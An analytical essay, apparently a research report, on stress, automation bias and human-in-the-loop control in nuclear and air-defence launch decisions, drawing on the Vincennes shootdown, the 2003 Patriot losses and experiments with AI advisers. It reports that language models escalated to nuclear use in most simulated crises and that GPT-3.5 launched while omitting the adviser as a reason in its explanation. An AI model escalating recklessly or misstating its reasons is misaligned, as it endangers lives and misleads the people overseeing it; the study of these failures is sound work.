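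According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the anti-air warfare coordinator had a sailor look up the flight in the timetable, but the sailor found no match, so the earlier mistake went uncorrected. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the airliner was 27 minutes late. A relaxed crew could have made both mistakes.

The altitude error is harder to explain without stress. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who reported on the aircraft over an internal voice circuit, announced that it was descending when his console would have shown it climbing. He was convinced that it was an F-14. Afraid that the officers would forget about it during the fight with the gunboats, he interrupted whenever he could, and towards the end he was yelling. The investigators called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested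 "scenario fulfillment", meaning that a person unconsciously distorts information to fit an expected course of events. He reported that the aircraft was descending and accelerating, as an F-14 on an attack run would be expected to do.

A simpler possibility is that he confused altitude with range, which really was falling, or that listeners may have mistaken one for the other. Some memories probably formed later. The air controller supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through 33 seconds after the first missile struck. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, could not establish whether they had reached that conclusion independently. If all four were repeating one error from the same voice circuit, their agreement adds little evidence, as with readings from sensors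 that share a fault.

Rogers decided about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft, and his attention during that time was mostly on the gunboats. The ship made a full-rudder turn at 30 knots to keep its remaining gun on target, and books and equipment fell from the consoles. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time, so he depended on his senior air warfare officer, who passed on a report that the aircraft was descending without checking it. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, noted that a quick look at the readout directly in front of that officer would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The officer explained that he "had no reason to doubt" his colleagues. The check would have taken a second or two, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation. The officer had also stopped looking for evidence against a conclusion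 that everyone around him seemed to share.

Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, arguing that Rogers would have had to treat even an unidentified aircraft as a possible attacker. The timeline doesn't show who was right. Rogers had already heard that the aircraft was an F-14 when he held fire at 20 miles. He fired at about ten miles, after hearing that it was descending, but the shorter distance could also explain why he fired.

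The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, provides a partial comparison. Two of its crew recalled judging that the aircraft was a "Haj flight", their name for a regular passenger service, and its captain, who had noted an altitude of about 11,000 feet, considered it no threat. But the Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading towards it. The ship's crew had better conditions for reading the data and less reason to fear what it might mean, so the comparison can't separate the effect of stress from that of expectation.

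### Whether Aegis recognised the airliner

Some writers cite the Vincennes shootdown as an example of algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's output even when it is right. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output.

According to the investigation, Aegis gave the crew an accurate course, speed and altitude and the Mode III code, but no conclusion that they could have rejected. Crowe wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft" and that this was still a matter for human judgement. The radar operators could not tell how large a contact was. An operator had entered the label "unknown–assumed enemy" in the system, and the label was later "F-14".

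Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the system. The Mode III code was poor evidence of a civilian flight, because military aircraft can also transmit in Mode III and Iranian ones had done so. The steady climb was a better clue. The crew misread or overlooked accurate data, but they also put too much faith in one electronic reading, the stray military code. Trusting the machines more would have helped them with the altitude but made their error over the military code worse.

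### Brezhnev at the button

Much less is known about how national leaders would react. In a command exercise in 1972, Soviet leaders heard a briefing on an imaginary American attack that would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85% of the country's industrial capacity. Burr and Savranskaya report that, according to a Soviet general who was there, the General Secretary, Leonid Brezhnev, "trembled" when he had to push a button as part of the exercise, and asked the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, "this is definitely an exercise?"

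This account comes from one man, interviewed about two decades later, and the American analysts who collected these interviews warned that time and selective memory distort such accounts. The general saw Brezhnev's hands but could not know his reasons. If the story is accurate, Brezhnev was afraid of launching, even in a rehearsal. That suggests he would have been reluctant to order a real strike on doubtful evidence. During an actual alarm, though, he would also have feared that missiles were on their way to Moscow, and nobody can say which fear would have been stronger.

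Brezhnev's question also illustrates the main limit of laboratory research, which is that volunteers know they are in an experiment. Researchers can't ethically make them believe that their families are about to die or that they are about to kill millions of people. Even the officers in Lieberman's exercise knew that it would end and that nobody was trying to kill them.

People may not always do worse in reality than in experiments. *Psychological Aspects of Military Performance in Hot Environments*, a military medical text, points out that performance may differ between combat, training and the laboratory, and may vary with experience and motivation. An officer with years of practice might be steadier than a student in an experiment, but a head of government may have rehearsed the procedure once or never. Most experiments also test individuals for about an hour, while a nuclear crisis could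 involve a dozen officials who have slept badly for two weeks. Experiments can show that stress narrows attention and that fear and anger have different effects, but not how likely a particular president would be to launch on a false alarm.

### Filling the gaps in a simulated crisis

The European Leadership Network, a group of former and current officials and experts, tried to approximate a nuclear decision with a simulation. Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, describe a workshop in which military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers played through the same crisis three times. In the first round, they had ordinary intelligence and diplomatic options. In the second, the organisers added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption. In the third, the organisers kept these and added warnings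 marking the points where bias might enter a decision.

The participants named seven biases that they considered especially relevant:

- illusion of control, the belief that one can fine-tune escalation or reverse it;
- inherent bad faith, the assumption that the adversary is always deceiving;
- peaceful defensive images, in which one's own preparations look defensive and identical ones by the adversary look aggressive;
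- perceptual bias, or misreading ambiguous information;
- interpersonal bias, such as groupthink and deference to rank;
- overconfidence in one's own judgement or in technical systems;
- worst-case thinking.

The participants' comments on ambiguity resemble what happened on the Vincennes. They thought that when information is missing, people often fill it in with what they already expect instead of waiting or asking more questions. Once a group has a working interpretation, its members tend to dismiss alternatives because considering them would slow the decision. People also defer to whoever speaks with the most confidence. On the Vincennes, they deferred to a junior sailor because he reported so insistently, and the investigators noted that he saw the officer in charge of his team as weak.

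Worst-case thinking can push a leader to act even without fear or anger. Participants observed that leaders worry more about missing a real attack than about reacting to a false one, partly because hesitation would be harder to defend afterwards. This reasoning overlooks the possibility that a mistaken nuclear launch would leave nobody to judge the decision. In the launch formula, giving more weight to a missed attack means treating V as very large.

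The workshop provides limited evidence. Pogrebna and Paul report reflections rather than measured effects, and give no figures for how decisions changed between rounds. The groups discussed bias before they played, so they were looking for it. They also played the rounds in the same order, so any improvement in the third could have come from practice. The list is best read as informed opinion about which biases to look for, though it agrees with older research on how governments misread each other.

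### Whether hesitation protects people

Stress and emotion cause many errors, but Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College in Kansas, argues in *Salvific User Error* (*Survival*, spring 2026) that launch decisions would not be better without them. According to a detailed summary by RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, he holds that doubt, fear and caution help to keep deterrence stable and that a purely rational approach would lead to catastrophe. He thinks AI can help with intelligence and data analysis but should not decide on a launch.

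One of Orlando's examples is from 5 October 1960, when a new radar in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. Its signals had bounced off the Moon as the Moon rose over Norway. In Orlando's account, the radar station explained the error before NORAD had informed the president. Hesitation helped only because it gave that explanation time to arrive. Orlando also cites Petrov, though in the disputed version in which Petrov kept the alarm to himself.

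The Vincennes case partly supports Orlando. Rogers had announced that he would fire at 20 miles, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. A machine following the announced rule would have fired about a minute and a half earlier. The delay gave the crew time to correct the identification, but they instead wrongly reported to Rogers that the aircraft was descending.

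Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, doubt that people can keep meaningful control in fast wars. Their essay *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* compares commanders to workers on an accelerating conveyor belt. When decisions arrive faster than people can consider them, people cope by approving many at once, deferring to the machine or changing its settings without permission, which leaves them in control only in appearance. Hill and Gerras suggest that an AI designed to be sensitive to human risk might make more compassionate choices than a person advised by AI. They also cite research in which people judged job applicants as less human after learning that an algorithm had selected them, as a sign that AI advice may affect human decisions in strange ways.

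Their argument is strongest for conventional war with thousands of targets. A nuclear launch is more likely to be a single decision, so there may be no steady stream of targets to process, although a president could still face a flood of reports. Whether a machine would be compassionate also depends on what its designers program it to prioritize and on whether it still does so in situations they did not foresee. A machine would not have yelled or misread the altitude out of fear, but it might still have shot down the airliner, even with accurate data, if it had followed the crew's rule about unidentified aircraft that ignore warnings.

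Current AI models also show that a decision-maker without adrenaline isn't necessarily restrained. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The result means that compassion would have to be built in and tested, but it does not refute Hill and Gerras, because the models were not designed to minimise casualties. Tests of a machine in a simulated crisis also have some of the same limits as tests of people.

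After the Vincennes incident, Fogarty and Crowe proposed a more modest change, which was to make it possible to show altitude on the large screens. Crowe also suggested displaying whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The captain would still make the decision, but he would no longer have to rely on a frightened sailor to tell him that an aircraft was climbing.

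## When a person in the loop stops judging

A person can approve a launch without judging whether it is justified, although supporters of semiautomatic systems assume that the person does both. If an officer approves every launch the system recommends, the result is the same as if the system were fully automated. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns that for this reason a human in the loop can give people a "false sense of security".

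### What makes approval a judgement

A person's approval is a safeguard only if they refuse more often when the machine is wrong than when it is right. An officer who rejected one alarm in ten at random would stop as large a share of justified launches as of mistaken ones. To do better than chance, the officer needs:

- evidence that does not come from the machine itself;
- enough time to use that evidence;
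- knowledge of how often the machine is wrong, and in what conditions;
- the freedom to refuse without breaking an order or expecting punishment.

Approval can become a formality if any one of these is missing. The crew in Perimeter's bunker, for example, would have had little evidence except what the system gave them, whereas the American duty officers in June 1980 could consult separate sensors.

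Human judgement doesn't always improve the result. Kahn gives the example of Navy F/A-18 pilots, who follow an instruction in their manual to stay out of the loop during a catapult launch from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they can. The Navy can compare pilots with computers over a great many take-offs, but nobody has a comparable record of how well a machine recognises a nuclear attack.

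### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong output, such as by approving a launch because of a false alarm. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert, such as by overlooking a real attack that the software had filtered out. In a semiautomatic system, a mistaken launch requires an error of commission, because somebody has to approve it. If a system fires unless someone vetoes it, an error of omission is enough, since the launch goes ahead if the supervisor misses the fault. Supervisors may also feel less responsible for a launch they failed to stop than for one they approved. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same.

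Algorithm aversion leads people to reject correct output, which is the opposite mistake to automation bias. Reducing automation bias doesn't necessarily increase aversion, because a well-informed user can tell good advice from bad. But a user who just trusts the machine less will accept less bad advice and also reject more good advice.

A more accurate machine can be harder to supervise. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who has checked 500 outputs and found them all correct has little reason to check the next one carefully. Modern AI's errors are also often plausible, so a quick look may not reveal them.

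A more accurate machine makes the person and machine together less safe if the person's checking deteriorates enough to outweigh the gain in accuracy. If e is the machine's error rate and c is the share of its errors that the person catches, errors get through at a rate of e(1 − c). The figures below are invented.

| Machine errors per 1,000 outputs | Share the person catches | Errors that get through per 1,000 |
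|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 2 |
| 4 | 40% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 |

In the second row, the machine has improved, but the person and machine together make slightly more mistakes. In the third row, they make fewer mistakes than before, although the person catches none of the machine's errors. Greater accuracy can therefore be worth having even if it makes people careless. But in a system like the third, the person no longer exercises judgement in practice, so safety depends entirely on the machine's error rate. For nuclear warning, nobody can measure that rate in the conditions that matter most.

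### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Researchers have run few experiments on how military users respond to AI advice. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, 45% of those they had invited. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or younger who had some university education, taken from a 2022 survey in nine countries.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practised for five rounds with feedback and no time limit, then completed ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. The harder rounds hid one of these three features. After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice from what they believed was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers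 described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. They made the advice right or wrong at random. In the remaining rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

For the main comparison, the researchers used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
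|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong advice, among trials with wrong advice (regression estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The regression estimates are about twice as high as the raw percentages because they use a different denominator. The 516 and 1,592 trials appear to include all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Nobody could follow wrong advice in a round where the advice was right, so including those rounds roughly halves the percentage. The regression used only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes towards AI.

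These figures may understate the cadets' advantage. Wrong advice could mislead only participants whose first answer was right, and the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing. If each group was as accurate in the timed rounds as in practice, wrong advice led the cadets to abandon a right answer about 11% of the time and the civilians about 35% of the time. These are rough estimates, because the practice rounds had no time limit.

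The figures for algorithm aversion are much less informative. If about half of the advice was correct, an aversion rate of 44% or 45% of all trials would mean that participants rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe. The researchers probably counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. Someone who identified the aircraft correctly, learned that the AI agreed and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The results therefore don't establish their conclusion that aversion was more common than automation bias.

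It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training helped them, but say they cannot prove it. In the regression, neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes towards it predicted who would follow wrong advice. The groups also differed in nationality and sex, and the civilians had answered three years earlier, when people had less experience with AI tools.

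Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested, compared with 4.6% otherwise. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, though, both kinds of adviser were right equally often, so the cadets were relying on an uninformative label. Their response would be sensible in a real command centre if the description were accurate, but officers there would depend on the testers for that.

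The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the cadets received a small amount of course credit for it. It could not reproduce fear, fatigue or a long, uneventful watch. It also tested only errors of commission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to correct themselves.

### When a little knowledge increases reliance

The civilian data came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, an earlier study in which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same task to 9,000 adults. They scored participants' background in AI from their knowledge, familiarity and experience, and estimated how often people with different scores changed their answer after receiving AI advice. The rate was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% as background increased, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little background know enough to be impressed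 by AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

Some of the advice was right, so some of these changes were improvements, and the curve measures reliance rather than bias. The estimate for the most knowledgeable also rests on few people, since the average score was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the pattern is real, a short introductory course could make officers rely on AI more than they would with no training. But the study compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show what happens to the same people as they learn.

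### When people can't check the evidence

The West Point participants could compare the aircraft with a guide. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission in which 135 participants had to rely on memory. They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians, and then had to say which symbol had accompanied one of the images. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire.

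When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, although the robot had warned them that it could be wrong. Giving an answer before hearing the advice did not protect them. The people who changed their minds had been less confident to begin with, and it can be reasonable for someone who is unsure to defer to a competent adviser. Participants could not tell that this adviser was useless, because they could not see the symbols again and nobody told them which earlier answers had been right.

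An early-warning officer could be in a similar position. If software combines thousands of measurements into one assessment, the officer may have nothing to compare it with except a general impression of the political situation.

### An AI adviser recommends a nuclear strike

Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* summarises an undergraduate thesis experiment that put 113 people in a position resembling Petrov's. They worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had 1 minute and 45 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

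One group had no AI adviser. A second had an adviser whose assessments matched the outcome in each of the first four crises. A third had an adviser that failed badly in one of those crises, reporting a high risk when the indicators showed a low one. In the fifth crisis the indicators again suggested a low risk, but both AI advisers reported a 67% chance of attack and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

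| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI adviser | 8.8% |
| AI adviser with no earlier failure | 31.4% |
| AI adviser with one earlier failure | 9.1% |

These percentages fit groups of 34, 35 and 44 people, of whom 3, 11 and 4 launched. Because the groups are so small, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the reliable adviser is wide, from roughly 5 to 41 percentage points. The experiment is fairly good evidence that the adviser had an effect, but not of how large it was.

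The effect may not have been automation bias. No group received advice from a human, so participants might have been equally willing to follow a general. People also have some reason to trust an adviser that has been right four times in a row. But participants were told that the AI had assessed the same 25 indicators they could read themselves. Its report therefore added no independent evidence of an attack, and at most showed that the indicators could be read differently.

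In the survey, 68% of participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and no one's decision had real consequences. Tao thinks the effect could be smaller or larger in practice. Leaders might check more carefully when millions of lives were at stake, but they might also have worked with a reliable system for years rather than four short exercises. Petrov's task was also different because he had to assess an alarm and could not order a strike.

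The most encouraging result is that one earlier failure seemed to remove the effect. However, the final warning was false, so someone who had decided to ignore the AI would have done just as well as someone who examined its advice critically. To distinguish the two, an experiment would also need a final crisis in which the AI was right and the participants' own reading of the indicators was wrong.

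### Whether experts do better

Most of these participants were doing an unfamiliar task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on AI systems that explain their output, found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four used experts doing tasks that matched their work. Other studies of such experts did find bias, but the evidence was much weaker. Many of the remaining studies recruited online workers, who had little reason to take care over each answer.

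Experts can also defer to a machine's wrong advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026, *Stuck on Suggestions*) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with help from an AI. Half of the estimates had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, but in about 7% of the assisted assessments, an expert whose first estimate was on the right side of a diagnostic threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. Time pressure made these mistakes larger but not more frequent. Experts who were more experienced, or had been more confident when working alone, relied less on the AI.

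Deferring to a machine need not mean adopting its answer completely. Researchers measure partial deference by the weight of advice,

ω = (F − I) / (A − I)

where I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. Suppose an officer puts the chance of an attack at 10%, sees a machine's estimate of 67% and settles on 38%. The officer has given the advice a weight of about 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's figure influenced the experts' final estimates almost as much as their own first estimates did, and that its influence grew under time pressure. The officer in this example may feel that they have used their own judgement, and in part they have, but the machine has almost quadrupled their estimate. If it used the same sensor data as the officer, that is probably too large a change.

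Pathologists can also learn from thousands of real tumours. An early-warning officer may have worked with the equipment for years without seeing a nuclear attack, so experience may help the officer recognise familiar faults but not a real attack.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, so it is fully automated with a human on the loop. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led his laboratory's later work on operator vigilance.

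The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery. The criteria for this classification were very broad because programmers had based them on missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado happened to meet them as it began its descent.

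The crew had about one minute to decide. They sent an electronic identification query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay and had no wider picture of the airspace. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft because its path was changing.

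The missing reply was weaker evidence of a missile than it must have seemed. Silence would multiply the odds of a missile rather than a friendly aircraft by about 20 if 1 in 20 friendly aircraft failed to answer, but would only double them if half failed to answer. The true figure isn't public, but the Army knew that identification was unreliable. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the Army acknowledged in a briefing that the share of aircraft positively identified in earlier exercises and tests "remains too low".

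The crew followed the rules of engagement, but they also needed to consider how rare enemy missiles were. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the campaign and only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. If computers mistook one coalition flight in 4,500 for a missile, there would be about nine false alarms, as many as there were real engagements. Yet crews had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

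Sources differ on how automatic this engagement was. The Ministry of Defence says the crew decided to fire and launched the missile, as they would in semi-automatic mode. Hawley considers the use of automatic mode a cause of both losses, and the Defense Science Board called the operating protocol "largely automatic". If the crew did authorise the shot, they had little independent evidence, little time and a mistaken idea of how reliable the system was, so their approval added little to the computer's classification.

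After this loss, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until a person had taken a second look. Later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. In Hawley's account, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for an engagement. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18.

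In this case, nobody decided to shoot. The director either did not know that the system was in automatic mode or forgot under pressure what that meant. The director meant the order to work like the Soviet preliminary command, but the Patriot arrangement did not require a separate launch order afterwards.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after the missile was launched. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, and that the crews had done what the Army taught them to do. He had warned about the automatic mode in 1992. In his view, an inadequately trained crew turns an automated system into "a de facto fully automated system". He also doubts that people can stay alert through long periods in which nothing happens. An Army general described this problem to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute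 of panic".

Patriot also performed well against real ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Hawley accepts that people are too slow to control every step of such an engagement and could not cope with a large salvo. The automation that contributed to the loss of two aircraft was therefore useful against the missiles Patriot was there to stop.

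### Remedies

Training is the best-supported remedy, especially if operators see the machine fail. In Tao's experiment, one obvious failure brought launches back to the level of the group without AI. After 2003, the Army added incidents like the Patriot losses to its training and taught operators how to query the system's classifications. But Hawley reports that crews still made similar mistakes in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. The Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and it moved people to other jobs before they became fully proficient.

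Hawley therefore recommends training on difficult cases instead of rote drills, and longer periods in the same role. This advice is consistent with the finding that pathology experts' reliance on AI decreased with experience. For nuclear crews, most of these cases would have to be simulated, and they should include attacks as well as false alarms. Otherwise, crews might learn to dismiss every warning.

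Interface design can help if it makes checking easier. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the most effective designs encourage users to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, so adding one is not enough. Explanations may also be misleading. When Tao gave the same nuclear crises to two language models, one of them, GPT-3.5, launched in nine of ten runs after working with the reliable adviser, and in five of those nine it did not mention the adviser's warning as a reason.

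Tao's results also show why a second AI is not necessarily an independent check. Neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 launched in the final crisis without the adviser, but with it GPT-3.5 launched in 90% of runs and GPT-4 in 40%. Both models are now old and Tao ran each condition only ten times, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But any model that receives another model's conclusion can repeat its error. Tao recommends running such systems separately, with different training data, and not letting one use the other's output.

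Other remedies give people better evidence. The British inquiry led to recommendations for a cockpit warning when the identification equipment fails and for a check with a control authority after take-off. Either could have alerted the Tornado's crew to the fault before they flew towards a Patriot battery. The Defense Science Board wanted better links between air defence systems and more operator control over major actions. These proposals address causes the investigators identified, but neither investigation tested whether they would prevent similar losses.

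Taking the decision away from the crew is more drastic. In 2003, the Army briefing recommended operating Patriot manually. After the second loss, the Air Force prohibited batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Patriot batteries did not fire again in the campaign, but no more ballistic missiles arrived either, so nobody learned whether the batteries could still have stopped them. Hawley thinks approval would often have come too late.

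None of the experiments tested the freedom to refuse, because participants could reject the advice without penalty. Refusing may be much harder for a crew that has spent years practising prompt obedience. Armed forces could test this by adding unannounced false alarms to their exercises and giving crews credit when they correctly hold fire.

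## Why fully automated launch is considered more dangerous

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, as having promised to keep people in charge. This adds little safety if an officer approves whatever the machine recommends. In 2022 the United States promised to involve a person in every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons, according to *Nukes and AI*, ChinaTalk's interview with two former US officials. In survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, members of the British public thought a nuclear threat was more likely to end in accidental use if an automated system backed it, but members of parliament did not.

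The argument against full automation has six premises:

1. Sensors and software will sometimes produce a false trigger, an event that meets the launch conditions when no attack is under way.
2. Nobody can then stop the launch, because the system doesn't need anyone's approval.
3. Engineers write the launch rules in advance and can't foresee every situation.
4. No two countries have ever fought each other with nuclear weapons, so engineers have no real data with which to train or test the system.
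5. If two adversaries both automate, their systems can escalate faster than people can intervene.
6. Nobody can undo a nuclear launch.

Some of these premises apply just as much to people. An officer also receives false alarms, has never seen a nuclear war and can't recall a missile. But with full automation, a false trigger leads straight to a launch, the rules stay fixed even when they don't fit the situation, and everything can happen very quickly. The premise that nobody can intervene is weaker for a system with a human on the loop, since a supervisor might notice the mistake in time.

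### How much a person reduces the risk

A simple model shows how much difference a person could make. Its figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. Let λ be the number of false triggers per year, c the share of them that a person stops, and T the number of years. If false triggers occur at random and independently of each other, the chance of at least one wrongful launch is

P = 1 − e^(−λ(1 − c)T)

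If a fully automated system produces one false trigger per 1,000 years, the risk of a mistaken launch over 50 years is about 4.9%. Adding a person who stops 90% of false triggers reduces that risk to about 0.5%.

But people can also cause wrongful launches that no machine has recommended. A commander might disobey orders or mistake an exercise for an attack. If people cause h such launches per year, then

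P = 1 − e^(−(λ(1 − c) + h)T)

A person reduces the overall risk only if h, the rate of human-caused launches, is less than cλ. With these figures, that means fewer than 0.9 such launches per 1,000 years, or about one every 1,100 years.

| Arrangement | False triggers per 1,000 years | Share a person stops | Human-caused launches per 1,000 years | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | 1 | 0% | 0 | 4.9% |
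| Careful person who never launches wrongly alone | 1 | 90% | 0 | 0.5% |
| Careful person who sometimes does | 1 | 90% | 0.5 | 3.0% |
| Break-even point | 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 4.9% |
| Person who usually defers to the machine | 1 | 20% | 0.5 | 6.3% |
| Fully automated, with a better machine | 0.1 | 0% | 0 | 0.5% |

The size of h depends on the officer's powers. In most accounts of Perimeter, the officer can launch only after the sensors have registered an attack, and so can prevent a wrongful launch but can't start one alone. In that design h is close to zero, and even an officer who stops one false trigger in five makes the system safer. The officer's presence could still do harm indirectly if it led engineers to accept a less reliable machine. If the officer stops 90% of false triggers, the rate of false triggers would have to rise tenfold before the benefit disappeared.

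Automating retaliation also doesn't remove other people's power to launch. If a president can still order a strike, the risk that the president will do so by mistake exists with or without the automated system, so it doesn't affect which arrangement is more dangerous.

According to the table, a machine with a tenth as many false triggers would be as safe by itself as the original machine with a careful person. But it would be hard to show that such a machine exists. To be 95% confident that it produced fewer than one false trigger per 10,000 years, engineers would need about 30,000 years of operation without one. They could simulate those years, but the result would be only as reliable as their guesses about what the sensors would detect in a nuclear crisis.

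The model leaves out the chance that a person will refuse to retaliate against a real attack. Anyone who values retaliation, or the threat of it, would see that chance as a drawback.

### A false indication of attack in Dead Hand

The model treats a false trigger as a single event, but several things have to go wrong together before a system like Dead Hand launches by mistake. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND paper, sets them out in a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. Barrett uses Dead Hand as another name for Perimeter. At the top of the tree is a Russian launch against the United States, which requires all of the following:

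- Dead Hand exists and works.
- Russian leaders perceive a crisis or a conventional war with the United States.
- They activate the system.
- The system registers an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow and, at about the same time, loses contact with the nuclear command.
- The operator lets the launch proceed.

Further down, the tree lists two possible causes of the apparent explosion, a meteoroid and a nuclear terrorist attack. Communications might fail because of a cyberattack, criminal activity or a technical accident.

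A meteoroid explosion can be mistaken for a nuclear detonation. In October 1990 an asteroid exploded over the central Pacific with the energy of more than a kiloton of TNT. US satellites registered it as a possible nuclear event, and the Department of Defense needed several months to establish what it was. Barrett cites an estimate of about eight such explosions a year worldwide, one of them of at least 20 kilotons. If they are spread evenly over the Earth, one of a kiloton or more should occur within 100 kilometres of Moscow about every 2,000 years. If Russia activated Dead Hand for one week a year, such an explosion would occur while the system was active about once in 100,000 years. A launch would also require communications to fail at the same moment.

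Requiring two conditions therefore works well against unrelated accidents, but much less well when one event can cause both. A terrorist bomb in Moscow would set off the sensors and could also cut the lines to the leadership. An attack by a third country, such as China, would be a greater problem, because Barrett expects it to combine explosions with attacks on communications. In these cases the sensors would correctly detect an explosion, but the system would wrongly treat it as an American attack. Engineers could add rules for terrorists and for China, but not for possibilities they had not thought of.

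Barrett also describes a scenario in which terrorists set off a nuclear weapon near Washington and, two minutes later, another in the Moscow region. The official on duty in the bunker feels the second blast but doesn't know about the first. The console shows that all the conditions are met, and the official has an hour to launch. News of the explosion near Washington would suggest that the United States was a victim too, but that news can't reach the bunker.

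A fully automated version would remove the operator's step from the tree and launch once the other conditions were met. The protection lost would depend on what the operator could have done with the hour. The operator could, for example, wait for more explosions, since an American attack would probably bring many. A machine could apply the same rule, but an operator could think of it on the day even if the designers had not.

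### Why a vulnerable side might automate

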